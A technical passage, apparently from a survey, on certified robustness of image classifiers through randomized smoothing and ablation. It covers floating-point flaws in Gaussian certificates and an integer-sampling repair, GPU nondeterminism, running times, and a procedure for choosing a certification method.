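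The method also works on whole images. Voráček and Hein constructed a two-class classifier with 100% certified accuracy at distance 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, but each image had an adversarial example within distance 1.

The certificates fail because the Gaussian proof assumes that adding noise to two nearby images produces many of the same noisy copies. In computer arithmetic, a single noisy value from one image may have a 99% chance of being reachable from the other, but a copy matches only if every value in it is reachable. If half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image have that 99% chance, the chance of a match is at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about two in ten million, so the votes for one image provide almost no information about the votes for its neighbour.

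These classifiers were designed to produce false certificates, and Voráček and Hein found no substantial errors in the certificates of ordinary networks. They worry that a company could use the trick to fake robustness on a test set that a regulator is known to use.

### Sampling the noise from integers

Their repair takes advantage of the fact that image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255.

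1. Define the noisy value as the original plus Gaussian noise, rounded to the nearest whole number and limited to a fixed range.
2. Compute the probability of each possible whole number in high-precision arithmetic.
3. Draw a random 64-bit integer and use these probabilities to convert it into a noisy value.

The computer never adds Gaussian noise to a pixel, so that addition can't leave a trace. The Gaussian certificate still applies because it holds for any base classifier, and the rounding in step 1 counts as part of the base classifier. The 64-bit integers only approximate a continuous distribution, but the chance that this affects any of 100,000 copies of an ImageNet image is below four in a million.

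With this method, the pixel classifier gets a certified distance of 0.6, which no longer reaches the black pixel. For ordinary networks, certified accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the standard method's.

The repair's extra computing time depends on whether images share noise samples. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.82 seconds with the standard method, 9.87 with the repair when all images shared one set of samples, and 31.70 with the repair when each image had new noise. On ImageNet, with 10,000 copies, the times were 8.65, 8.67 and 129 seconds. Voráček and Hein regard the slower sampling as an implementation issue.

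Sharing noise samples across images leaves each certificate's failure probability unchanged, but the failures are no longer independent, so one unlucky set of samples could cause failures on many images. Also, α bounds the failure probability only if the images are chosen without knowledge of the noise. An attacker who learned a deployed system's noise samples could design an image to fit them, so predictions on images from untrusted sources need fresh noise.

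### Whether ablation has the same problem

Ablation doesn't have this problem because it copies the retained pixels without any arithmetic. An ablated image that contains no attacked pixel is therefore identical, to the last bit, before and after the attack. This requires ablation to come before any step that mixes pixels, such as adjusting brightness by the image's average, which would spread the attack into every ablated image.

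The base classifier must also give identical copies identical labels. Networks sum long lists of numbers, and because of rounding, the total depends slightly on the order of addition. According to *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025), a given GPU routine returns identical output for identical input, but the software may choose a different routine when the number of inputs processed together changes. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) adds that the routine may also differ between GPU models. If a copy's top two scores are nearly equal, its vote could then change even though the attack did not alter that copy.

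Running the classifier with the same hardware, software and batch size should prevent this. *DiFR* (2025) describes routines whose results don't depend on batch size, which remove much of the variation on fixed hardware. An experimenter can also add two votes to the required lead for each unstable copy. For column smoothing, the final comparison is between whole numbers of votes, so it involves no rounding.

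Certificates from analysing the network itself are more exposed to floating-point error. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found adversarial examples inside the certified distances of linear classifiers and an MNIST network, even though no sampling was involved. Subtracting a small safety margin did not always help, so they propose interval arithmetic, which bounds the rounding error. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, fooled every verifier they tested with networks that behave differently depending on the order or precision of the arithmetic. A vote over ablated copies uses the labels that the running network returns, so such a network can invalidate its certificate only if the order or precision changes after certification.

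### Running times

Levine and Feizi and Cohen and colleagues both timed their methods on the same model of graphics card, though with different networks on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Copies per image | GPU-seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Columns, MNIST | 28 | 0.0013 |
| Blocks, MNIST | 784 | 0.0096 |
| Columns, CIFAR-10 | 32 | 0.0062 |
| Blocks, CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 0.170 |
| Columns, ImageNet | 224 | 2.49 |
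| Gaussian noise, CIFAR-10 | 100,100 | 15 |
| Gaussian noise, ImageNet | 100,100 | 110 |

At these speeds, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about a minute with columns, 28 minutes with blocks and 42 hours with Gaussian noise. Randomized ablation needs 10,000 to 100,000 copies per image, so it is also hundreds or thousands of times slower than columns.

On ImageNet, column smoothing used about 450 times fewer copies than Gaussian noise but was only 44 times faster. Both methods used a ResNet-50, so the smaller speedup probably comes from overhead in Levine and Feizi's program. Salman and colleagues later processed the same number of bands with a ResNet-50 in about 0.15 seconds per image.

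Exact voting takes the same time whether the user wants a certificate or only a label. Sampling takes much less time for a label alone than for a certificate. Cohen and colleagues' PREDICT took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 copies, at 65% accuracy. Testing a single attack size can also be quick. Voráček's betting method took an average of 0.05 seconds to determine whether a CIFAR-10 image was certifiable at radius 0.5, less than block smoothing takes.

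### A procedure for choosing

The choice can be made in four steps.

1. **Count the distinct copies.** Decide which attack the certificate must cover, choose a smoothing method that covers it, and count the copies that this method can produce.
2. **Compare the count with the sampling budget.** If the budget is 10,000 copies and there are only 1,024, classify them all. The exact count is cheaper and also allows the plurality condition without any confidence bounds.
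3. **If there are too many copies, look for a smaller set.** Bands, blocks, fixed groups of pixels and coordinated noise all reduce the number. Calculate the overlap probability for the smaller set, then measure certified accuracy on validation images. A restriction is worthwhile only if the base classifier still works well and Δ stays well below one half.
4. **If sampling is still necessary, choose a bound.** Measure how many votes go to classes outside the top two. With 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality favours separate bounds on the winner and the most-observed rival once that fraction exceeds about 0.2%. The majority-class bound is better for two-class problems and nearly unanimous votes.

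The choice in step 4 should be based on validation images or on the first, smaller sample. Computing both certificates from the same votes and keeping the larger one gives two chances of error, so α would have to be divided between the two certificates.

### A 5 by 5 patch on CIFAR-10

Scattered pixels leave far too many copies to count, but 1,024 blocks or 32 columns are well within the budget.

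The restriction improves the certificate here because the attacked pixels lie close together. Columns certified more than four times as many images as scattered pixels did. Blocks certified slightly fewer images than columns and took 28 times as long, so columns are the better choice for this base classifier.

PatchCleanser certifies far more images but needs hundreds of network runs. Neither defence has any estimation error, so the choice between them depends on accuracy and computing time.

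### A sparse attack on MNIST

Against an attacker who can alter any 8 pixels, bands and blocks give poor protection because the changes can be scattered. Randomized ablation has too many copies to count, so its votes must be sampled. Hammoudeh and Lowd's fixed groups of pixels allow exact votes, and they did better than randomized ablation once they used run-off voting. Exact votes are therefore the better choice if training and storing about 60 submodels is acceptable.

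Randomized ablation needs only one network. To certify a digit, the network classifies 11,000 ablated copies of it. This would take about 0.14 seconds at the speed measured for block smoothing on MNIST, which used the same network design. Using more copies would improve the results little.

The majority-class condition favours settings that retain more pixels, so an experimenter should choose the bound before using it to tune the number of retained pixels. If the deployed system must return a label under attack, certifying one pixel more than required leaves PREDICT enough margin to do so.

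### Gaussian noise on ImageNet

Continuous noise can produce infinitely many noisy copies of an image. Even in Voráček and Hein's integer version, each of an image's 150,528 colour values can take thousands of levels. Using the same random shift for every pixel would leave few enough copies to count, but it would break the certificate.

A simpler base classifier doesn't help either. Cohen and colleagues prove that Gaussian smoothing doesn't change any of a two-class linear classifier's labels, and the certified distance is the distance to the decision boundary, which is easy to compute without smoothing. Lin and colleagues' faster method treats a deep network as locally linear, so its vote shares are approximate.

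Sampling is therefore necessary. A confidence sequence needs the fewest copies to test one distance, but finding the largest certifiable distance still takes around 100,000 copies.

With 1,000 classes, separate bounds on the winner and the most-observed rival are the better default, especially when the noise is strong. For a fixed test set, the integer sampler with shared noise adds only 0.02 seconds per image. A deployed system needs fresh noise for each prediction. 100 copies would take about 1.3 seconds at the speed Voráček and Hein measured.
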